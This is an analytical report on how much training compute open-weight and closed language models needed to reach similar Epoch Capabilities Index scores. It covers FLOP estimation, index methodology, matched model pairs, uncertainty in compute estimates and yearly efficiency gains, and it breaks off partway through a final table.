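# Capability per training FLOP: open-weight versus closed language models

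## Training compute, capability scores and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and they generally improve when developers use more training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that prediction error falls along a smooth power law as compute grows.

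Some pairs of recent models do not fit that pattern well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives similar capability scores to Grok 4 (147.4), from the American company xAI, and DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5.0e26 FLOP (5 followed by 26 zeros) and training DeepSeek-V3.2 about 4.2e24, less than a hundredth as much, but it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative.

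Grok 4 is a closed model, available only through a service, while DeepSeek-V3.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. The two score nearly the same, but in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the same scale.

### Counting the operations

The usual rule for estimating training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

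where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads in training. A text that the model reads twice counts twice.

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model reads the token and makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and takes twice as many FLOP. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size for every table of parameters, one to find the correction to the parameters and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. Each adds 2 FLOP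 per parameter, which brings the total to 6.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives both its active parameter count (32 billion) and the number of tokens it was trained on (15.5 trillion).

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0e24 FLOP

The rule counts only active parameters. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so most of its parameters are not used for any given token. Applying the rule to all 1.04 trillion parameters would give 9.7e25 FLOP, about 32 times too high. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the organisation fills in its database, also counts only the active experts.

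The product of N and D also doesn't show how a developer divided the compute budget between them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives an extreme example. A formula based only on total compute would rate a useless one-parameter model trained on 1e24 tokens as equal to a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, because both come to 6e24 FLOP.

The rule leaves out several kinds of computation. One is part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in its context. The compute this part needs grows with the length of the context, and Kaplan and colleagues left it out because their contexts were short relative to the width of their models. The textbook chapter puts it at roughly T / 8W of the rest, where T is the context length in tokens and W is the model's internal width. Moonshot trained K2, which has a width of 7,168, mostly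 on contexts of 4,096 tokens, so attention adds about 7 per cent. A late stage of training used contexts of 32,000 tokens, which raises the addition above half, but that stage covered only 60 billion tokens. These figures are rough because the formula assumes a more conventional layer than K2's. They suggest that the omission is harmless for a model like K2, but would not be for a model trained mainly on very long documents.

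A smaller discrepancy arises because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them, as Moonshot did for parts of K2. The chips then perform more operations than 6ND, which counts each step once.

Compute for post-training, the stage after the main run, has to be counted separately. Moonshot fine-tuned K2 on worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. Writing an answer takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. The figure of 6 applies only when the model is then trained on that answer. Estimating the total therefore requires knowing how much text the model generated as well as how much it trained on. The 3.0e24 FLOP for K2 excludes post-training, and Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate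 column of its database.

### FLOP, chip-hours, dollars and a company's total compute

A FLOP count describes work done. Chip-hours describe how long the hardware was busy doing it, and the two come apart because no chip runs at its rated speed throughout a large training run. Dollars depend in turn on what an hour of chip time costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, link the three:

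chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which can perform 9.89e14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent on such chips for pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, K2's 3.0e24 FLOP would take between 2.4 and 5.6 million chip-hours and cost between $3.6 million and $17 million, a nearly fivefold range.

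The number format a chip uses widens the difference between capability per FLOP and capability per dollar. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 1.513e15 FLOP per second for training in an 8-bit format, about one and a half times the 16-bit figure. At equal utilisation, a developer who can train in 8 bits finishes the same run in two-thirds of the time. Epoch AI counts operations the same way in every format, so training in 8 bits reduces chip-hours and dollar cost but not the FLOP count. Two developers can therefore rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

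Analysts can also convert chip time into FLOP, and they rely on this when a developer discloses its hardware use but too little about the model. OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of running one V100 chip for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch AI multiplies this time by the chip's peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent to get 8.1e21 FLOP. It prefers to calculate compute from the model's size and training data when it can, because converting from chip time usually requires a guess about utilisation.

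The compute discussed so far is for a single training run. A company's total compute is far larger, since its researchers also test ideas at small scale, generate training data, and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. Over periods of a year, they accounted for 22.6 per cent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent of $216 million at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had published accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The final run's share of the FLOP may well be higher than its share of spending, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy. Even so, if one model took a hundredth of the compute of another, we can't directly infer how much compute either company needed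 to develop its model. We also can't infer the companies' overall size. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, ten times its research compute spending in 2024.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Individual benchmarks, the standardised tests developers use to compare models, are poor measures of capability over the long run, because strong models all score nearly full marks on tests that separate weak ones, and weak models score zero on tests hard enough for strong ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

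The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty, and a slope that describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

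A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes as capability moves above or below that level. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a fitted difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model at 140 on the index should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI distinguishes better between models near its difficulty and less well between models further away.

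Models do not all need to be tested on the same benchmarks. If one model has been tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, its two scores help to estimate how much harder the new one is. This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. The fit uses only the scores, not training compute, release date or developer, so an analyst can later compare the index with compute without circular reasoning.

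*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, reports that a single number per model accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variance in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. That is a good fit for so simple a model, but two models with the same index value can still differ on particular skills. The index values are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from 144.4 to 154.3 for Grok 4 and from 143.3 to 152.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the one-point difference between them means little.

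The capability scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues show that adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes both the zero and the unit by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparisons between models.

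This rules out measuring efficiency as index points divided by FLOP. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 has an index value of 126.0 and an estimated 2.1e25 training FLOP, while GPT-5 has an index value of 150 and a speculative 6.6e25 FLOP. GPT-4 therefore gets 6.0 points per 1e24 FLOP and GPT-5 gets 2.3, which makes GPT-4 look more than twice as efficient. But Epoch AI could subtract 120 from every value on the scale without changing any predictions. GPT-4 would then get 0.3 points per 1e24 FLOP and GPT-5 would get 0.5, reversing the ranking.

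Dividing a capability score by training FLOP would be misleading even if the score had a natural zero. Ho and colleagues model capability as rising with the logarithm of training compute, so within a family of models built by the same method, each tenfold increase in FLOP adds about the same number of points. Points per FLOP therefore fall steadily as a developer scales up, and the smallest models always seem the most efficient. It is more useful to compare how many FLOP each developer needed to reach the same score. Shifting or stretching the scale does not change this comparison, because two models with equal scores stay equal.

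### Compute ratio, compute multiplier and effective compute

The compute ratio is the training FLOP of a closed model divided by the training FLOP of an open-weight model with about the same score. For Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, it is about 119 if both compute estimates are accurate.

Scores seldom match exactly, so it helps to know how much compute one point represents. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast capability rises with compute within three generations of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Converting their average to the index, using the paper's values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, implies that each additional point takes roughly a quarter more compute. The conversion is crude, and the estimates for the three generations differ considerably. At a quarter more compute per point, correcting for the one-point gap would lower the ratio of 119 to about 95, and a gap of 8 points would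 correspond to a factor of about six.

A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better method reduces the FLOP needed for a given result. If an ordinary method needs 1e25 FLOP to reach an index value of 140 and an improved method needs 2.5e24, the improved method has a compute multiplier of 4. Effective compute is physical FLOP times the multiplier, always relative to a stated baseline. If a developer uses 1e25 FLOP with the improved method, its effective compute is 4e25, the amount the ordinary method would have needed for the same result.

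Suppose a closed developer uses the ordinary method with 1e25 FLOP and an open-weight developer uses the improved one with 2.5e24. Their models have equal effective compute and equal scores, so the ratio of their training compute, 4, is the improved method's multiplier. The multiplier can't be inferred this way from real pairs of models, because a ratio of 4 could also arise if someone overestimated the closed model's FLOP or if the open-weight developer prepared its model for the tests. The count could also leave out work such as long post-training or the compute another company used to generate the answers the model trained on.

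Multipliers also depend heavily on the baseline. In experiments for K2, Moonshot trained small mixture-of-experts models that each used 8 experts per token but chose them from pools of different sizes. To reach the same prediction error, models with K2's pool size of 384 needed 1.69 times fewer FLOP than models with a pool of 64, and 1.15 times fewer than those with a pool of 256. If those factors held at full scale, K2's 3.0e24 physical FLOP would amount to 5.0e24 of effective compute relative to the pool of 64, and 3.4e24 relative to the pool of 256. It is uncertain whether they do, because K2's own run was thousands of times larger than the experiments. Ho and colleagues had the same problem with their own estimates, because they did not have enough data to test whether a method saves more at 1e25 FLOP than at 1e21.

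## Open and closed models with the same score: how much compute each used

Among pairs of open and closed models with nearly equal scores, the compute ratio ranges from below 1 to about 120. The table matches eight closed models with open-weight models that scored within two points of them on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores, their 90 per cent intervals and the compute estimates are Epoch AI's as of late May 2026. The word after each compute figure is Epoch AI's confidence rating for the entry.

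| Closed model | Score | Training FLOP | Open-weight model | Score | Training FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (Jul 2025) | 147.4 (144.4–154.3) | 5.0e26, Speculative | DeepSeek-V3.2 (Dec 2025) | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) | 4.2e24, Likely | 119 |
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | 137.7 (135.1–142.7) | 3.8e26, Likely | DeepSeek-V3, new version (Mar 2025) | 137.2 (134.7–142.6) | 3.3e24, Confident | 115 |
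| Grok 3 (Apr 2025) | 139.2 (136.3–145.0) | 3.5e26, Likely | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 139.9 (137.4–145.2) | 3.5e24, Confident | 100 |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) | 6.6e25, Speculative | Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | 5.8e24, Likely | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | 142.0 (139.5–148.5) | 3.3e25, Likely | DeepSeek-R1, new version (May 2025) | 142.2 (139.2–148.2) | 4.0e24, Confident | 8 |
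| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 126.0 (121.5–134.0) | 2.1e25, Likely | Qwen2-72B (Jun 2024) | 125.7 (122.4–129.9) | 3.0e24, Confident | 7 |
| Qwen3-Max (Sep 2025) | 144.9 (139.8–159.4) | 1.5e25, Speculative | Qwen3-235B, reasoning version (Jul 2025) | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) | 4.8e24, Likely | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) | 130.0 (127.6–135.6) | 2.7e25, Speculative | Llama 3.1 405B (Jul 2024) | 129.1 (126.5–133.6) | 3.8e25, Confident | 0.7 |

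The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Kimi K2.5 is a successor to Moonshot's K2.

The five open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot each used between 3.3e24 and 5.8e24 FLOP, a range of less than a factor of two. The closed models matched with them used between 3.3e25 and 5.0e26 FLOP, a factor of 15. The ratio of closed to open training compute therefore depends mostly on which closed model is used for the comparison. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and Claude scored four points higher with about a twelfth of the compute. The ratio is 115 with GPT-4.5 and 8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Openness can't explain this difference because both models are closed.

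### Why the largest closed models make poor yardsticks

The three ratios of 100 or more involve Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, closed models that each took over 1e26 FLOP to train. None of them seems to have used its training compute efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the informal name for a smaller Anthropic model from October 2024.

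GPT-4.5 scored close to what Meta's 2024 methods would have produced with the same compute. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* related benchmark scores to compute for Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend. The index values roughly agree. GPT-4.5 took ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scored 8.7 points more. Meta's models imply that each extra point takes a quarter more compute, so a tenfold increase should add about 10 points. The ratio of 115 therefore mostly reflects how far DeepSeek had moved beyond Meta's 2024 methods by March 2025, and doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 badly.

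Some of that movement came after pre-training. DeepSeek-V3's December 2024 version scored 133.1, and its March 2025 version scored 137.2. Epoch AI records 3.3e24 FLOP for both, so whatever DeepSeek changed either used too little compute to affect the figure or is missing from it. Matching GPT-4.5 with the December version, and correcting for the 4.6-point gap between them, would give a compute ratio of about 40.

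Reasoning training made a larger difference. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained V3 this way to make R1, which scored 139.9 with about 6 per cent more compute than V3. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that such techniques let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance, although the figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. For example, a developer might spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model with $200 million of pre-training.

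OpenAI built GPT-5 by putting more post-training into a model smaller than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that the company did so because it didn't yet know how to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and had little time to find out because of competition. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the compute. If each additional point takes a quarter more compute, GPT-5 was about 90 times as compute-efficient. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, even though both GPT models came from the same closed company.

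### The choice of open-weight model matters as much

Six open-weight models scored within about a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0 and took an estimated 2.7e25 FLOP to train. The ratio of their training compute to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's varies widely among the six.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Score | Training FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Dec 2024 | 131.2 | 9.3e23 | 29 |
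| Gemma 3 27B | Google DeepMind | Mar 2025 | 131.1 | 2.3e24 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | Apr 2025 | 130.6 | 4.1e24 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | Sep 2024 | 129.4 | 7.8e24 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | Nov 2024 | 128.9 | 2.1e25 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 129.1 | 3.8e25 | 0.7 |

The ratio at the top of the list is about 40 times the one at the bottom, although every model listed is open-weight. Four of the six are American, including the three that used the least compute. Release dates account for some of the spread, since later developers could use methods published in the meantime, and regressions can correct for that. But release dates can't account for all of it, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Microsoft's Phi-4 were released less than five months apart.

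The compute figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is speculative, but the spread does not depend on it. xAI's Grok-2 scored 130.8 and was trained with 3.0e25 FLOP. Epoch AI labels that figure "Confident", which is unusual for a closed model. Replacing Claude with Grok-2 would raise every ratio in the table by only about a tenth.

### Open and closed models from the same developer

Some companies have released both kinds of model, which makes it possible to compare open and closed models without also comparing two companies.

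Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max used three times the compute of its open-weight Qwen3-235B and scored slightly lower, 144.9 against 145.8. But Epoch AI's score for Qwen3-Max is for an Instruct version, while the 235B model's score is for its reasoning version. The 235B model's Instruct version, from the same month, scored 139.1. That is 5.8 points below Qwen3-Max, about the gap ordinary scaling would predict from three times the compute. The interval for Qwen3-Max is nearly 20 points wide, so neither comparison is firm.

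Mistral AI's closed Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took an estimated 1.1e25 FLOP to train and scored 121.1. The company's open-weight Mixtral 8x22B, released that April, scored 121.2 with about a fifth of the training compute.

OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. It was trained with 4.9e24 FLOP and scored 140.8, which puts it in the middle of the Chinese open-weight models of the time. Kimi K2 scored 140.6 with 3.0e24 FLOP, and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored 141.4 with 4.4e24. GPT-5 used about 13 times the compute of gpt-oss-120b and scored 9 points higher. Ordinary scaling would require about 8 times the compute to gain 9 points, so GPT-5's higher score explains most of its extra compute. If Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5's compute is about right, OpenAI was training open and closed models with similar efficiency in August 2025.

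The largest ratio in the data is also between two OpenAI models. In a later version of the index, which covers models released up to August 2026, Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 137.6 and the small open-weight gpt-oss-20b at 136.8. Training gpt-oss-20b took 5.5e23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 used about 690 times as much compute. The interval for gpt-oss-20b's score extends down to 127.5, but even at that score, the ratio would be about 70 after correction. A small model can also benefit from text that a larger one generated, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the larger model's training should count towards the smaller one's compute.

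### How analysts estimate a closed model's compute

Most open-weight developers publish the size of the model, and many publish the number of training tokens, so anyone can apply the 6ND rule. For closed models, analysts have to use leaks and whatever they can observe from outside.

Analysts can convert chip time into FLOP if they know roughly which chips the developer used and for how long. They also have to assume a utilisation rate, but Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs, a range of less than a factor of two. The number of chips and the length of the run are harder to establish, and Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports of both.

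Prices and serving speeds give clues to a model's size. To produce each token, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory and compute with them, so a larger model is usually slower and more expensive to run. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood takes these prices as a probable sign of the model's size. Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate. But prices include a profit margin, and speed also depends on the hardware and how many users share it. Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which an analyst would have to guess even if the size estimate were perfect. If both estimates are three times too high, the compute estimate will be nine times too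 high.

When there is little else to go on, Epoch AI can work backwards from benchmark scores:

- It collects models whose compute and scores are both known and fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark.
- It reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score, and combines the results from several benchmarks.
- It checks the method by holding back some known scores and seeing whether the fitted values remain reasonable.

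The comparison depends on which models are included in the fit. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI included only models roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more efficient.

This method doesn't work for matched pairs. If an analyst infers a closed model's compute from a curve drawn through Llama models, the closed model will seem as efficient as Llama by construction. The ratio of its compute to a DeepSeek model's would then repeat the ratio of Llama to DeepSeek. Epoch AI advises users to exclude such estimates from any study of how benchmarks relate to compute, and records the estimation method in a separate column so that users can filter them out.

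### GPT-4.5: 3.8e26 or 4e27

The two main figures for GPT-4.5's training compute differ about tenfold. Epoch AI's is 3.8e26 FLOP, while Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use 10^27.6, or about 4e27, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Their figure would raise the compute ratio between GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 from 115 to about 1,200.

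The higher figure comes from applying 6ND to guessed parameter and token counts. Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took these counts for large closed models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They describe the counts as substantially uncertain and repeat their analysis without them. Counting a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters instead of its active ones would be enough to cause an error this large.

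Epoch AI has better evidence about GPT-4.5's hardware than about its size. Its analysis of OpenAI's spending estimated that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The analysis used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate. An H100 performs at most 9.89e14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6e26. The figure of 3.8e26 lies within that range.

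A run of 4e27 FLOP at the same utilisation would take 2.8 billion chip-hours, or more than three years on 100,000 H100s. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, it would cost between $4 billion and $8 billion. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research and training compute in 2024. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the cost of the run, but that would still be close to half of OpenAI's 2024 spending or more.

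OpenAI's description also fits the lower figure better. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, saying the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" after GPT-4. Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1e26, whereas 4e27 would be about 190 times GPT-4's compute. Tootoonchian also said that no single cluster had enough compute for the run, so a count of the chips at one site could be too low. That might justify raising Epoch AI's estimate somewhat, but not tenfold.

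The prices offer a rough cross-check. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP to train. If GPT-4.5 was 10 to 15 times larger, as the prices suggest, and was trained on about as many tokens, it took between 1e26 and 7.5e26 FLOP. Each line of evidence is weak, but all are consistent with a few times 1e26 FLOP.

### How far the ratios could be wrong

Each of Epoch AI's confidence labels stands for a 90 per cent interval. A Confident figure should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a Likely one within a factor of 10 and a Speculative one within a factor of 31. In powers of ten, these are roughly 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the errors in two figures are independent, the uncertainty of their ratio is the square root of the sum of the squares. For GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, this gives

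√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12

or a factor of about 13 either way. The ratio of 115 could then be anything from 9 to 1,500. The same calculation gives 2 to 7,600 for Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.6 to 110 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.2 to 720 for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. On the labels alone, the last two pairs might show no saving in compute at all.

The labels probably overstate the uncertainty at the extremes. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, so 31 times the compute would have cost about $15 billion. At the low end, a thirty-first of the estimate for GPT-5 is 2.1e24 FLOP, less than half of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. It is hard to believe that OpenAI trained its flagship with less compute than a model it was giving away. Each label also reflects the least certain of three figures (parameters, dataset size and compute), so the compute may be better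 known than the label suggests. The labels also depend on judgement. Epoch AI's guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, but its data table labels the same model Likely.

Errors in the scores matter less. The intervals in the first table are mostly 8 to 11 points wide, but much of that error is common to both models in a pair. Epoch AI refits the whole index on resampled benchmark results, and it compares two models within the same refit when testing whether one has caught up with the other. An error of 5 points in the gap between two models would change the ratio by a factor of about three.

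How long testers let a model reason also affects its score. In its October 2025 data, Epoch AI scored each setting separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 136.2 without written reasoning and 139.1 with an allowance of 64,000 tokens. In this case, the compute ratio is similar whether we compare models with or without reasoning. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, also got 136.2, for a ratio of about 10, while the May version of R1, which reasons first, got 139.6, for a ratio of about 8. Some scores have changed considerably since then. Kimi K2's score rose from 134.8 in October 2025 to 140.6 the following May, which is equivalent to a factor of about 3.6 in compute.

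### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were two of the first reasoning models, and DeepSeek released R1 only about a month after the full version of o1. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4e24 FLOP. Its estimate for o1, which it calls a "speculative guesstimate", is 4e25 FLOP, ten times as much.

The guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little compute. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI allowed 1 to 30 per cent of the base model's compute for post-training such models. Adding that to its range for GPT-4o gives 1.0e25 to 6.5e25 FLOP for o1, and a ratio of about 2.5 to 16.

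The compute ratio also depends on the version of R1. The May 2025 version scored 142.2, close to o1's 142.8, but the 3.5e24 FLOP in Epoch AI's table is for the January version, which scored 139.9. Correcting for that three-point gap would lower the ratio of o1's compute to R1's to about 6. R1 probably took several times less compute than o1, although Epoch AI adds that many claims about its low cost were exaggerated.

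### Closed models released after GPT-5

Epoch AI gives no training compute for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.20. Among closed flagships released after GPT-5, it has a figure only for Qwen3-Max. We therefore can't calculate a compute ratio for the strongest American models of late 2025 and the first half of 2026, even where an open-weight model has a similar score.

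The newest open-weight models with a compute estimate can be compared only with GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took an estimated 9.7e24 FLOP and scored 149.2 in the later version of the index, against 150 for GPT-5. GPT-5 took an estimated 7 times as much compute, but it came out more than eight months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157.3, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though a model tuned to the benchmarks can score above its general ability. Neither of those OpenAI models has a compute figure, so no ratio can be calculated.

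In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, because the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. A closed model trained with as much compute as GPT-4.5 would have used about 40 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A year later, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the compute that large AI developers use for research, training and inference. Those estimates cover whole companies, so the share that goes into any one model remains unknown.

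## Regressions that separate scale, date and developer

A later model usually needs less training compute to reach a given score, whoever trains it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much compute as the company's GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both models come from one company, so a difference between companies can't explain the gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this example, along with other GPT models, to infer that compute efficiency improved by a factor of two to five each year.

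Later developers benefit from better data as well as newly published methods. They have replaced raw web text with filtered text and text that other models wrote. Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the gain.

In six of the eight matched pairs, the open-weight model came out after the closed one, so part of the compute ratio in those pairs is due to the time between releases. Analysts can try to remove that part with a regression, a statistical fit over many models that estimates how scores change with one factor while the others stay fixed.

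### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho and colleagues describe each model with a simple equation:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the model's capability and F is its training FLOP. The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. If two models have the same capability and the same k, the ratio of their training compute is

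F(old) / F(new) = e^((b(new) − b(old)) / k)

Estimating k is the difficult step because developers tend to increase compute and improve their methods at the same time. Fitting one line through all models would therefore count some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. Ho and colleagues avoided this by estimating k from the three Llama families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because the four models in each share a training method. The average k was 0.168 in the paper's original units.

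They held k fixed, calculated b for other models and tracked it over time. Among models that were the most capable at release, excluding those trained on a larger model's outputs, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

Other reasonable choices give very different answers. Those that Ho and colleagues tried include:

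| Method | Annual fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope of the three Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Slope of Llama 2 only (k = 0.20) | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Slope of Llama 3.1 only (k = 0.12) | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |
| Slope of all models with a compute estimate | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
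| One regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Direct search for cheaper models of similar capability | about 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

A low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so the calculation attributes more of the observed improvement to better methods. This is why Llama 3.1 gives such a high rate. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain its low slope, and they trust the result less, but they had no strong reason to drop it.

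Direct comparisons that use only dates and compute also can't separate progress over time from differences between developers, as Ho and colleagues illustrate with GPT-5 and Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Treating that gap as a month of progress would imply a 5^12-fold improvement per year, or about 244 million-fold, but the gap is mostly a difference between the two companies.

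Later estimates haven't narrowed the range much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an already reached capability falls. It gives a weighted average of 60-fold a year, a median of 16-fold and an overall guess of 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI guesses 10-fold a year, with an interval of 2 to 50, when post-training is included.

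Policy documents use different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold.

### Correcting the matched pairs for date

We correct a compute ratio for date by dividing it by the annual rate raised to the number of years between the two releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came out three months apart. At 6-fold a year, that gap corresponds to a factor of about 1.6, so the ratio falls from about 8 to about 5. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 came out a little under six months apart, which corresponds to a factor of 2.3, so their ratio falls from about 11 to about 5.

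The table repeats the calculation for other annual rates.

| Assumed annual fall in compute | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 / Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.3 | 11.4 |
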